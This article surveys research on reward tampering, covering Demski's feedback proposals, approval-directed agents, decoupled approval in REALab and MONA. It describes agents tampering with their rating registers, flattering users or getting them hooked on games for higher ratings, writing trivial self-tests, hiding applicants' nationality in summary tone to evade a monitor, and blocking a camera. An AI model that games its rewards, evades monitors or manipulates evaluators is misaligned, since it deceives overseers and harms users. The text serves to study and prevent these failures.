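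The assistant no longer has an incentive to change the user's opinion, but it may still change it by accident. If two honest reports score 6 and 6.1, and the second would leave the user with a lasting, groundless fear, the assistant would choose the second because its objective does not include the fear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed by side effects. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open challenge.

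Scoring such plans is also difficult. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally cannot determine the effects their method needs, so the designer has to rely on a causal model of how the user's opinions develop.

Demski's wording also needs care when the AI can ask a person for their judgement. An AI that ignored all influence on its estimate would, like the TI-unaware agent, have no reason to ask. A usable rule would have to ignore changes to the person's judgement but still count what the AI learns about it. In practice, the same conversation often changes a person's judgement and reveals it. A doctor who explains a treatment's side effects may change what the patient wants, which is partly why the doctor explains them.

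The designer must also decide whether to apply the patient's standards from before the conversation or after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences an AI can change, so they may judge the same event differently at different times. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the AI impractically cautious.

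### Demski's later posts

Demski wrote two more posts in the series and later included all three in *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019), a collection described as brainstorming. The posts are about finding better ways to include people in the feedback process.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. Judging success by its world model instead of its camera images, as Hibbard proposed, should stop it from fooling itself with a video of a bridge. But the system might learn that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building in these examples". That interpretation fits the training data at least as well as the intended one. More examples can't correct it, because people have to label those too.

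Demski's tentative solution is to have people judge the system's hypotheses, for instance by classifying bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This would distinguish the intended definition, which counts such bridges, from the faulty one, which doesn't. It again raises the problem of translating a system's internal models into terms people can understand. Demski gives up hope that one change will solve the whole problem, and expects each improvement to bring new problems at a higher level.

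The third post, on recursive quantilization, is an attempt to bring in feedback at all of these levels. A quantilizer is designed to limit how hard it optimizes. The designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, over which the scoring rule's average error is at most c. The quantilizer then chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction f of these actions, so its expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.01 and f is one tenth, that limit is 0.1.

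Somebody still has to supply the trusted distribution. Demski proposed learning it from human feedback with another quantilizer, which needs its own trusted distribution, and so on through higher levels. This approach gives up on finding a scoring rule that is safe to optimize fully. Demski called it fairly hopeless but worth exploring. The main worry was that people would struggle to give useful feedback at even slightly higher levels, where they must judge distributions of plans instead of individual plans.

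*Recursive Quantilizers II* revises the proposal and explains why it might fail. If the trusted distribution has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a catastrophe, choosing from its top tenth could raise that chance to as much as 1 percent. Using the result as the next trusted distribution could raise it to 10 percent, and a third round could raise it to 100 percent, which leaves no guarantee. Each round might also get better at detecting catastrophes, but Demski could not show that the improvement would be large enough, and began to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point.

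By then, Demski had also changed what the system was supposed to learn. *Learning Normativity* focuses on norms, which people negotiate with one another and which need not come from maximizing any set of values. The revised proposal aims for a system that can completely reinterpret people's feedback, since some of it may be corrupt, but never entirely ignores the people themselves. These aims conflict, and Demski concedes that a partly trained system could easily start ignoring people on important matters where it was sure they were wrong.

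## Rating actions the agent did not take

People can also give feedback by rating an agent's actions one at a time, before anyone has seen the results. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed agents that work this way and called them approval-directed. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its evaluator would rate each available action if the evaluator thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. This rating, called approval, reflects the action's likely consequences, so any foresight in the agent's behaviour comes from the evaluator.

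In chess, such an agent makes the moves its evaluator thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. It acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and the evaluator, so the weaker player limits how well the agent plays. Christiano accepted this drawback because mistakes in the design should do less harm. If a bored evaluator rates actions carelessly, the agent will probably act carelessly too, and somebody will notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake.

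The evaluator's ratings have to show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and the evaluator knows whether it will. If the evaluator gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the evaluator would instead give −1,000 for crossing a bridge that is about to collapse, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

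Demski read the proposal as an attempt to turn the hard problem of wireheading into the easy one. The proposal uses the person as the function that an observation-utility agent queries, instead of having the agent infer what the person wants. Demski thought two difficulties remained. Designers have to trust the agent's learned model of the person's ratings, and the agent has to compete with others that plan ahead.

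A reader of Christiano's proposal raised another objection, that if some action could manipulate the evaluator into giving top ratings, the agent would seem to have every reason to take it. Christiano answered that an action can affect its rating in two ways, because it is what the evaluator rates and because it can change the evaluator. Suppose action X raises all ratings by 0.2, but the evaluator always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X, whether or not X has happened. A standard RL agent compares X's rating after the manipulation with Y's rating without it, so it chooses X, which scores 0.1 higher. An approval-directed agent compares the two ratings under the same conditions, so it chooses Y.

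This comparison requires ratings of actions that the agent does not take, and Christiano proposed asking the evaluator for some. But a program that learns from such ratings still receives them after the agent has acted, perhaps by manipulating the evaluator.

### A model of corrupted feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) models this situation as a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an RL task. The corrupt feedback version adds a channel through which the agent asks questions and receives answers that may be distorted.

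At time t, the world is in state S_t. The agent takes an action A_t and also submits a query K_t, which may be about a different action. The evaluator's true feedback is

D_t+1 = δ(S_t, K_t)

where δ is the feedback function. The agent does not necessarily receive this value. It receives

c(S_t+1, K_t, D_t+1)

where c is the corruption function. S_t+1 is the state after the agent has acted, so an action can change the rating that arrives next.

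The process also contains a true reward function, which Kumar and colleagues use only to measure how well the agent did. The agent's designer chooses what kind of feedback δ provides, such as rewards, demonstrations or approval. For a personal assistant, they base the true reward on the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. The corruption is the difference between those preferences and what the user reports, which depends on the user's state of mind and sources of information.

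REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. It has no protected channel for rewards. A program stores each piece of feedback in a register, usually made of two blocks, and the agent receives the distance between them along one axis as a number. To send a 3, the program places one block, the offset block, 3 units from where the other block, the base, originally stood. The agent can push, carry or throw either block.

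Moving the offset block distorts only the current number, because the program puts the block back when it writes the next number. Moving the base distorts every later number as well. The researchers wanted both kinds of distortion because a person may give one distorted answer or undergo a lasting change in preferences.

Kumar and colleagues describe the blocks in REALab as a very crude approximation of a user. An agent can collect every apple without knowing that the blocks affect its feedback, whereas an assistant has to learn how its user reacts in order to do its job. Some agents discovered tampering only after the researchers moved the blocks closer to the apples. The researchers therefore regard failure in REALab as a strong warning, but accept that a method that succeeds there may still fail with people.

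### Drawing the query separately

Suppose an assistant occasionally asks its user for a satisfaction rating, writes the rating to a file and trains on the file. If the assistant rewrites the file to show the highest rating, ordinary training will reinforce the rewriting, because the rating arrives after the action has taken effect. The user could prevent this by rating a description of every action before the assistant carries it out, but the assistant would then have to wait for a rating at every step.

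*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to get a similar benefit without the wait. In this method, called decoupled approval, the agent takes one action, asks for feedback on another that it has drawn independently, and learns only from that feedback.

Their main algorithm is a policy gradient method. The policy gives each action a in state s a probability π(a | s), which depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ. Training changes θ so that highly rated actions become more probable. The algorithm works as follows:

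1. Give θ its starting values.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy, and separately draw a query k from the same policy.
4. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
5. Receive the possibly corrupted rating of k, d = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
6. Replace θ with θ + α × d × ∇log π(k | s), and go back to step 2.

Here α sets the size of the update, and ∇log π(k | s) is the change in θ that makes k more probable. The action a does not appear in the update, so it can affect it only by changing d. If the agent always asked about the action it took, so that k = a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient method trained on approval.

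The optimization is myopic, meaning that each update uses a single rating as the action's immediate reward and ignores later ratings. This suits approval because the evaluator has already considered the action's later consequences.

### Why an equal bonus cancels

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. The amount may depend on the state s′ that the agent has brought about, so write it as b(s′). The agent then receives d = δ(s, k) + b(s′), and the average update, leaving out α, is

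E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into two separate averages because the bonus depends on the action, the gradient depends on the query, and the agent drew the two independently. The second of those averages is zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible queries, whose probabilities always add up to 1, so the bonus disappears and the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. In ordinary training, the bonus and the gradient both depend on the action taken, so the last term does not split and the bonus remains.

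This result describes the direction in which training pushes the policy on average. Uesato and colleagues also prove that, for a simple policy that mixes two fixed strategies, the average update never lowers expected approval. They cannot prove that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy.

In a small example that uses numbers from the paper, an agent has two actions, "work" and "tamper". The evaluator's true approval is 1 for work and 0 for tamper, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. With ordinary coupled ratings, the agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper.

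If the agent instead draws its query separately from its action, let p be the probability that it tampers. A query about work returns 1 if the agent has worked and 11 if it has tampered, which averages 1 + 10p. A query about tampering returns 0 or 10 in the same two cases, which averages 10p. The average for work is therefore higher by 1 whatever p is. A single update can still favor tampering, for instance when the agent tampers, asks about tampering and receives a 10. Other updates offset this, including those where it tampers, asks about work and receives an 11.

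Tampering could also overwrite the rating with a 10 instead of adding to it. Queries about work would then average (1 − p) × 1 + 10p, and queries about tampering would average 10p. Work would still average higher, but only by 1 − p. If the agent always tampered, every query would return a 10 and the agent could learn nothing more. Uesato and colleagues restrict their proof to added bonuses because no algorithm can learn from feedback that may be corrupted arbitrarily.

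### Self-aggrandizing actions

The proof fails if tampering raises ratings only for queries about tampering. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it can raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about that action. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, where such actions may exist.

Suppose the bonus of 10 now applies only when the agent has tampered and asks about tampering. Queries about work always return 1 and queries about tampering return 10p on average, so tampering gets the higher average rating when p is greater than 0.1.

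To see how training behaves on either side of that point, suppose a single number θ sets p through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The average update to θ then depends on how the ratings work:

| Ratings | Average for "work" | Average for "tamper" | Average update to θ, divided by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1 | 10 | 9 × p(1 − p) |
| Decoupled, bonus on every query | 1 + 10p | 10p | −1 × p(1 − p) |
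| Decoupled, bonus only on queries about tampering | 1 | 10p | (10p − 1) × p(1 − p) |

A positive update makes tampering more likely. In the last row, an agent that tampers 5 percent of the time will on average tamper less as training continues. One that tampers 20 percent of the time will tamper more, which raises the average rating of tampering further. An untrained agent that picks between the two actions at random tampers 50 percent of the time, well above the tipping point.

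The tipping point is the difference in true approval divided by the bonus. Raising the bonus from 10 to 100 lowers it from 10 percent to 1 percent, so the method protects less against an agent that can corrupt its ratings more effectively. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but leave the proof to future work.

Christiano had noticed a similar tipping point when discussing approval-directed agents. An evaluator might disapprove of manipulation beforehand but approve of it after being manipulated. An agent that expects to manipulate this evaluator will then expect high ratings for doing so, which can make its expectation of manipulating self-fulfilling, while an agent that expects to behave well has no such reason to manipulate.

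### Q-learning needs a correction

Drawing the query separately does not always make decoupling work, even when the bonus applies to every query. Uesato and colleagues also built a version of Q-learning, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. When they left out one correction, the agent often learned to tamper in the two-action example.

The problem is that the same changing policy chooses both the action and the query, so the two are correlated over the whole of training even though they are independent at any given moment. While the agent favours tampering, it mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so most of the inflated ratings raise the estimate for tampering. If the estimate for work becomes higher, the agent mostly works and asks about work. The ratings are then no longer inflated, so the estimate for work falls back towards 1 and tampering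 soon looks better again.

The correction divides each update by the probability of the query, so the agent learns more each time it asks a rare question. Every action's estimate then moves towards its rating at the same average speed. The policy gradient method does not need a separate correction because its update uses ∇log π, which equals ∇π divided by π and so already includes the division.

The researchers ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the estimates favoured work more than 80 percent of the time. This happened in 98 percent of runs with the correction, 15 percent without it and no runs when the agent asked about the action it had taken. They also proved that the gaps between the estimates converge to the gaps in true approval if the correction is used and the bonus is equal on every query. Decoupling without the correction did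 better when the agent started out unlikely to tamper.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested their agents on a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is in another room, and the agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampered with if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

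| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return (total true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Plain approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback learned from true rewards that it could not alter. It had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate measures accidental tampering. The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often.

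Plain approval agents, which did not use decoupling, already achieved most of the improvement over standard RL. Like the decoupled agents, they learned from approval and considered only the immediate rating, but they always asked about the action they had taken. They collected apples and did not seek out the blocks, but when their route brought them close to a register, they picked up or threw its blocks to raise their rating. Decoupling removed the incentive to do this. With the policy gradient method, it reduced tampering from 18 to 6 percent. The return rose by only 0.3, which is too small a change to count as better performance given the variation between runs.

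Decoupling matters more when an agent's work gives it more chances to tamper. A robot that sorts parcels may rarely have one, but an assistant that talks with its evaluator all day has them constantly, so short-sighted training alone would do less to stop the assistant from tampering.

These results date from 2020 and average two training runs for each agent. The evaluator was a neural network that the researchers had already trained with access to the true rewards. It rated each action by how far its predicted future reward exceeded that of the average action. The agents therefore received accurate approval from the start. They also received far more ratings than a person could give, since each approval agent trained for roughly 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those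 methods did not decouple the query from the action.

The network also wasn't built to spot tampering. This is an advantage of the method, because designers can't expect to recognize every way an agent might tamper. The researchers tried penalizing a standard RL agent for any tampering that a trained detector caught, but the agent learned to evade the detector.

The REALab test was easier than the general problem in one respect, because it gave the agents little opportunity to take the self-aggrandizing actions that cause decoupling to fail. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can use the blocks to shift all later ratings by a constant amount, but not to permanently raise the ratings of particular actions. REALab still does not satisfy the equal-bonus assumption exactly.

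### When reading the query is enough to persuade

The algorithm assumes that asking about an action is harmless and that only taking the action can corrupt the rating. The experiment avoided a problem with this assumption by using blocks instead of a person. A person has to read or hear the query to rate the action, so the query itself could corrupt the rating.

The assistant in the earlier example earns a 6 for an honest report and a 9 for a flattering one. Its action is to hand in a report, so a query about that action will normally contain the report. When asked about the flattering report, the user reads the compliments and gives a 9, even if the assistant actually handed in the honest one. Flattery therefore gets the higher rating however rarely the assistant uses it, so there is no tipping point below which training is safe.

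The assistant could instead describe its action in neutral words, such as "hand in a weaker report that compliments the user". The user would presumably give this a 3, the report's rating without the flattery. But if the assistant writes the description, it can choose words that earn a higher rating. If another person or program writes it, they have to recognize flattery, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Decoupling therefore works better for actions that a person can judge from a plain description, like moving a block or rewriting a file, than for messages to the evaluator.

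Readers of Christiano's proposal discussed an extreme version of this problem. An agent with a perfect simulation of its evaluator could search through descriptions of long plans until it found one that brainwashed the simulated person into approving. One reply was that an agent that submits only single actions has less room for this attack. Another was that the harm would come from describing the plan, not from carrying it out. But a decoupled agent draws its actions and its queries from the same policy, so if a report persuades the user when submitted as a query, the agent also becomes more likely to produce that report as an action.

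Uesato and colleagues mention a related design that avoids this problem for some tasks, Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracles. These systems answer questions but are never trained on an answer that a supervisor has seen. For example, an oracle that forecasts tomorrow's temperature can be trained on days when nobody reads the forecast, by automatically comparing the forecast with the thermometer reading. This gives it no reason to write a forecast that influences its reader. The design would not work for the assistant's reports, because somebody has to read them to rate them.

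### When the evaluator comes to approve

An action may also change what the evaluator approves of, even if the queries are harmless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that gets its user hooked on games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up.

Suppose a user who isn't hooked on games would give 6 to "help with work" and 3 to "suggest a game". If playing games only improved the user's mood and added 3 to every rating, the change would cancel, as it does in the proof. But suppose a hooked user still gives 6 to "help with work" and now gives 9 to "suggest a game". If the user is hooked for a fraction q of the ratings, "suggest a game" averages 3 + 6q, which is more than the 6 for "help with work" when q exceeds one half.

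If the habit lasts, a few early suggestions may be enough to pass that point, because q depends on how long the user stays hooked, not on how often the assistant suggests games. Once the user is permanently hooked, all later ratings favour games by 9 to 6. Decoupling would then train the assistant to serve the user's new preferences faithfully.

Some people also want to be influenced. A user might ask an assistant to help them enjoy exercise, and would approve of each step beforehand. Christiano accepted that an approval-directed agent may manipulate its evaluator's judgement if the evaluator approves. The method cannot distinguish such welcome influence from influence the user would regret, because its standard is the evaluator's present approval.

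Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing an act of tampering, but the agent may first have to try the act to learn from the result. If the act permanently rewrites the program that computes the reward, the damage is done before the agent can learn from it. REALab doesn't test this case because it undoes any tampering at the end of each episode, as Rohin Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah thought decoupling might be more useful for future systems that reason about their training, because they could see in advance that they had nothing to gain from tampering. For systems that learn mainly by trial and error, decoupling works best when each act of tampering has a small effect.

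### Approval has to be accurate already

Shah liked the method partly because it requires fairly little of the evaluator. A user who considers the query "rewrite the ratings file" only has to notice that this would not help with the assistant's work, and does not have to recognize it as tampering or punish it. As long as the user gives the rewriting no credit, useful actions receive higher ratings.

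The method requires the evaluator to judge useful actions well, including their long-term effects, and decoupling makes this harder. An evaluator giving ordinary ratings can watch what follows an action before judging it, but one giving decoupled ratings sees only what followed from the action the agent took and has to imagine what would have followed from the action the agent asked about.

The right rating for an action also depends on what the agent will do next. The first move of a chess combination may deserve a high rating if a grandmaster will finish it, but a low one if a beginner will. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect the agent's present abilities, so the rating of the same move would have to change as the agent improves. Their simulated evaluator instead rated each action as if the agent would act well afterwards. They point to two proposals that might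 help people give better approval: amplification, in which the agent being trained assists its own evaluator, and debate, which structures the task to make judging as easy as possible.

A designer can also make rating easier by changing what counts as an action. People can rate "put the cup on the shelf" more easily than a command to a single motor in a robot's arm. But larger actions leave more room for tampering within a single step. An instruction that looks like a sensible part of the task could start a long series of smaller actions that ends with the agent altering its own feedback. Christiano, by contrast, wanted actions so small that a single one could hardly contain a whole plan for taking control.

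Careful ratings can still teach a program the wrong lesson. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its better answers to certain questions tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself, and when two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4 percent of the time. Yet when the researchers trained the first model on these rankings, the share of its answers containing "AI" rose from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent.

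The rankings recorded which answer was better but not why, so training rewarded the word along with the quality. Human raters given the same instructions showed the same pattern in their choices. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word to quality, so their experiment does not show how often such links arise on their own. They also did not test decoupled approval, but it would leave the link in place, because the agent's queries come from the same policy as its actions and would contain the same mixture of answers.

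### What later work kept

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies approval combined with short-sighted training for language models, but without the separately drawn query. It describes decoupled approval as having a similar aim to its own method but depending on stronger assumptions. Its incentive analysis confirms that an agent trained on approval still has a reason to manipulate the approver, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

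They also tested a scheme that they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. They rated each action by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring the outcome, and reward hacking returned. This does not directly test the 2020 algorithm, because the agent received a rating for the action it had taken. It does show that separating the agent from the source of its ratings is not enough to prevent reward hacking if those ratings depend on results that the agent can influence. In the 2020 experiment, the evaluating network predicted the value of each queried action without using its outcome.

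## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) in January 2025. At each step, the agent receives that step's own reward plus the evaluator's forecast of how useful the action will be later. It is not rewarded for the action's actual later consequences.

RL can give an agent foresight in two ways. The evaluator can build foresight into the reward, as a teacher does by praising a pupil's outline because she expects it to lead to a better essay. Ordinary RL relies mostly on the second way, strengthening early actions whenever high rewards follow them, whether or not anybody understands the connection. Farquhar and colleagues want all the foresight to come from the evaluator, so that training teaches the agent only long plans that make sense to the evaluator in advance.

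### Hacks that take one step or several

In single-step reward hacking, an agent takes one undesired action that receives a high reward, as when an assistant hands in a flattering report and gets a high rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. For example, an assistant might spend a month lowering its user's standards so that it gets better ratings afterwards.

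MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues consider harder to detect and more dangerous than the single-step kind. Early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no person has met before. The researchers illustrate this with a 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward function may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

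Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and then correcting the reward function. MONA is meant to prevent the hacks that nobody notices, which can't be corrected this way.

### The two objectives

Let r_i be the reward at step i, T the last step, and γ the weight of each step relative to the one before. When an ordinary RL agent chooses its action at step i, training pushes it to maximize the expected value of

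r_i + γ × r_i+1 + γ² × r_i+2 + … + γ^(T−i) × r_T

A MONA agent maximizes only

r_i + A_i

where A_i is the evaluator's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. An action that sets up a large reward ten steps later therefore gains nothing from it, unless the evaluator expected the benefit and included it in A_i.

Theorem 3.1 applies the path test for causal influence diagrams to both agents. An ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control every state that follows its action and the rewards at those steps, because a path runs from the action through each state to a reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the reward r_i and the approval A_i. Its action still affects later states and rewards, but these do not affect its objective.

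The proof assumes that A_i is a forecast. If the evaluator waits to see what happens before setting A_i, later states affect the objective again and the theorem no longer holds.

Short-sighted training can still produce a capable agent if A_i forecasts later reward well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A_i correctly forecasts the reward an optimal policy would earn after the action, the MONA agent is optimal too. If A_i forecasts what an expert would earn by taking over after the action, the MONA agent earns at least as much as that expert. Both results measure success by the reward function, so they show that the agent is capable but don't show that it is safe.

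### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It received a programming problem in ordinary language, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program. Each test paired an input with the output a correct program should give. A frozen copy of the same model scored the tests for valid inputs and correct outputs, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

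Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both training methods. Under ordinary RL, but not under MONA, the program's score also reinforced the agent's earlier choice of tests.

The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks, worth 0.1, and the agent's program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty and set γ to 1, writing thorough tests is worth 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 under ordinary RL, and writing trivial tests is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under MONA, both are worth 0.1, so the agent has no incentive to make its tests either easy or thorough. The quality of its tests therefore presumably depended partly on the model's existing tendencies.

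After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs than at the start, but their tests had begun to differ. In one problem, the agents had to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a blank space.

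By about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was hacking openly. When a problem asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

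Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary RL agent earned more training reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The MONA agent also tried easy tests during training, but did not adopt them as a strategy.

The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already so good at such problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored and learned. They also designed the task so that hacking would be easy to see. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never did it consistently, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would have prevented it.

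In another experiment, an agent summarized each loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary RL, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely penalized it. The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

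### Camera Dropbox

The coding and loan tasks had only two steps each. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, based on an earlier one by Armstrong. The grid is usually four by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in.

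The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. It can therefore earn more than the intended solution would by pushing one box in front of the camera, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing the first one in too. If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 16, their total rewards are 0.94 and 1.84.

To set the approval ratings, the researchers computed the best policy for the reward they intended, which gives −1 for a second box. They then rated each move by how well that policy would do from the resulting position. Pushing a box towards the camera delays the delivery, so it gets a lower rating than pushing it towards the hole.

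*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyses the results that Google DeepMind released for this gridworld and adds small pilot runs with a learned evaluator. The first two columns of results below come from the released data, and the last comes from Heath's best pilot run.

| | Ordinary RL | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
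| Behaves as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

Heath's learned evaluator consisted of two simple classifiers trained on sample episodes. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the agent's reward was the first probability minus the second. The agent never hacked in that run, but it mostly failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might have led to either competence or hacking. Most of the pilot configurations were run only once. The pilot doesn't show whether MONA works with an evaluator that has to learn what to approve.

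The perfect approval also made the experiment easier, because the researchers built it from a reward function that already penalized a second box. The coding task is better evidence that MONA can prevent a hack the evaluator does not recognize, since the model that scored the tests was not told to look for easy ones.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried settings between the two methods, in which training counts the rewards of the next few steps and relies on approval after that. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead was enough. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task reliably, but it hacked again when it looked too far ahead. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

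A designer would have to find that horizon without knowing how long the hack takes. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the further ahead it could safely look. For an unfamiliar task, the designer can only make a cautious guess.

In another test, MONA training began with an agent that already hacked every time. The agent unlearned the hack and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn that behaviour. MONA had therefore changed what the agent gained from hacking, not just kept it from discovering the hack.

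### Forecasts and outcomes

An evaluator can forecast an action's usefulness in several ways, which differ in how much they restrict the agent. The most cautious is to ask whether the action would help if the evaluator had to finish the task alone. The agent then gets no credit for a good first move in a plan that the evaluator could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to assume the agent will continue competently, since judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. They describe the approval in their main experiments as making this assumption.

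The evaluator could also consult a more capable forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on how well the action will turn out. This lets the agent pursue more ambitious plans, but the forecaster may predict a high reward for the wrong reason. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and bet that the decision will score well. The evaluator would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable.

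Approval can also draw on what happens when someone continues from the action, in a simulation or in the real world. This adds information the evaluator lacks, and at the extreme it becomes ordinary RL. In the experiments, reward hacking returned when the researchers computed approval from simulated outcomes.

This requirement separates MONA from most process supervision, in which a program or person rewards the individual steps of a solution. Developers sometimes derive those rewards from final results, and training usually still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The ordinary RL agent in the coding task received a separate reward for its tests and still learned to hack.

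In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, however, one of the researchers recommended letting the evaluator of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. The theorem allows this because the agent already has an incentive to control the state it immediately produces.

### The incentive to persuade the evaluator

A MONA agent has an incentive to control A_i, so it can still gain by misleading the evaluator, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. MONA therefore leaves the hard problem of wireheading unsolved within each step.

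MONA does help when manipulation raises only later ratings. Suppose an assistant can use one report to praise its user's judgement. The user rates that report 5 instead of 6, but the praise makes them less critical, so they rate each of the next ten reports 8 instead of 6. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total reward in ordinary RL is 5 + 10 × 8 = 85 for praise and 6 + 10 × 6 = 66 for honest work, so training favours praise. MONA counts only the first report's rating, which is 5 for praise and 6 for honest work, so it favours honest work.

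If the praise immediately earns a 9, MONA teaches the assistant to use it. The user may then become less critical as a side effect, even though this change adds nothing to the assistant's reward for the praise. MONA trains on the changed user's ratings just as it does on the earlier ones. MONA removes the incentive to corrupt future feedback, but does not ensure that the feedback stays reliable.

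As with decoupled approval, much therefore depends on what the agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can still evaluate accurately, and to keep it well below the size that could do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that threshold is for a highly capable agent. The researchers also mention that the agent could explain each action before receiving approval. This would help the evaluator follow unfamiliar ideas, but would also give the agent more opportunity to mislead.

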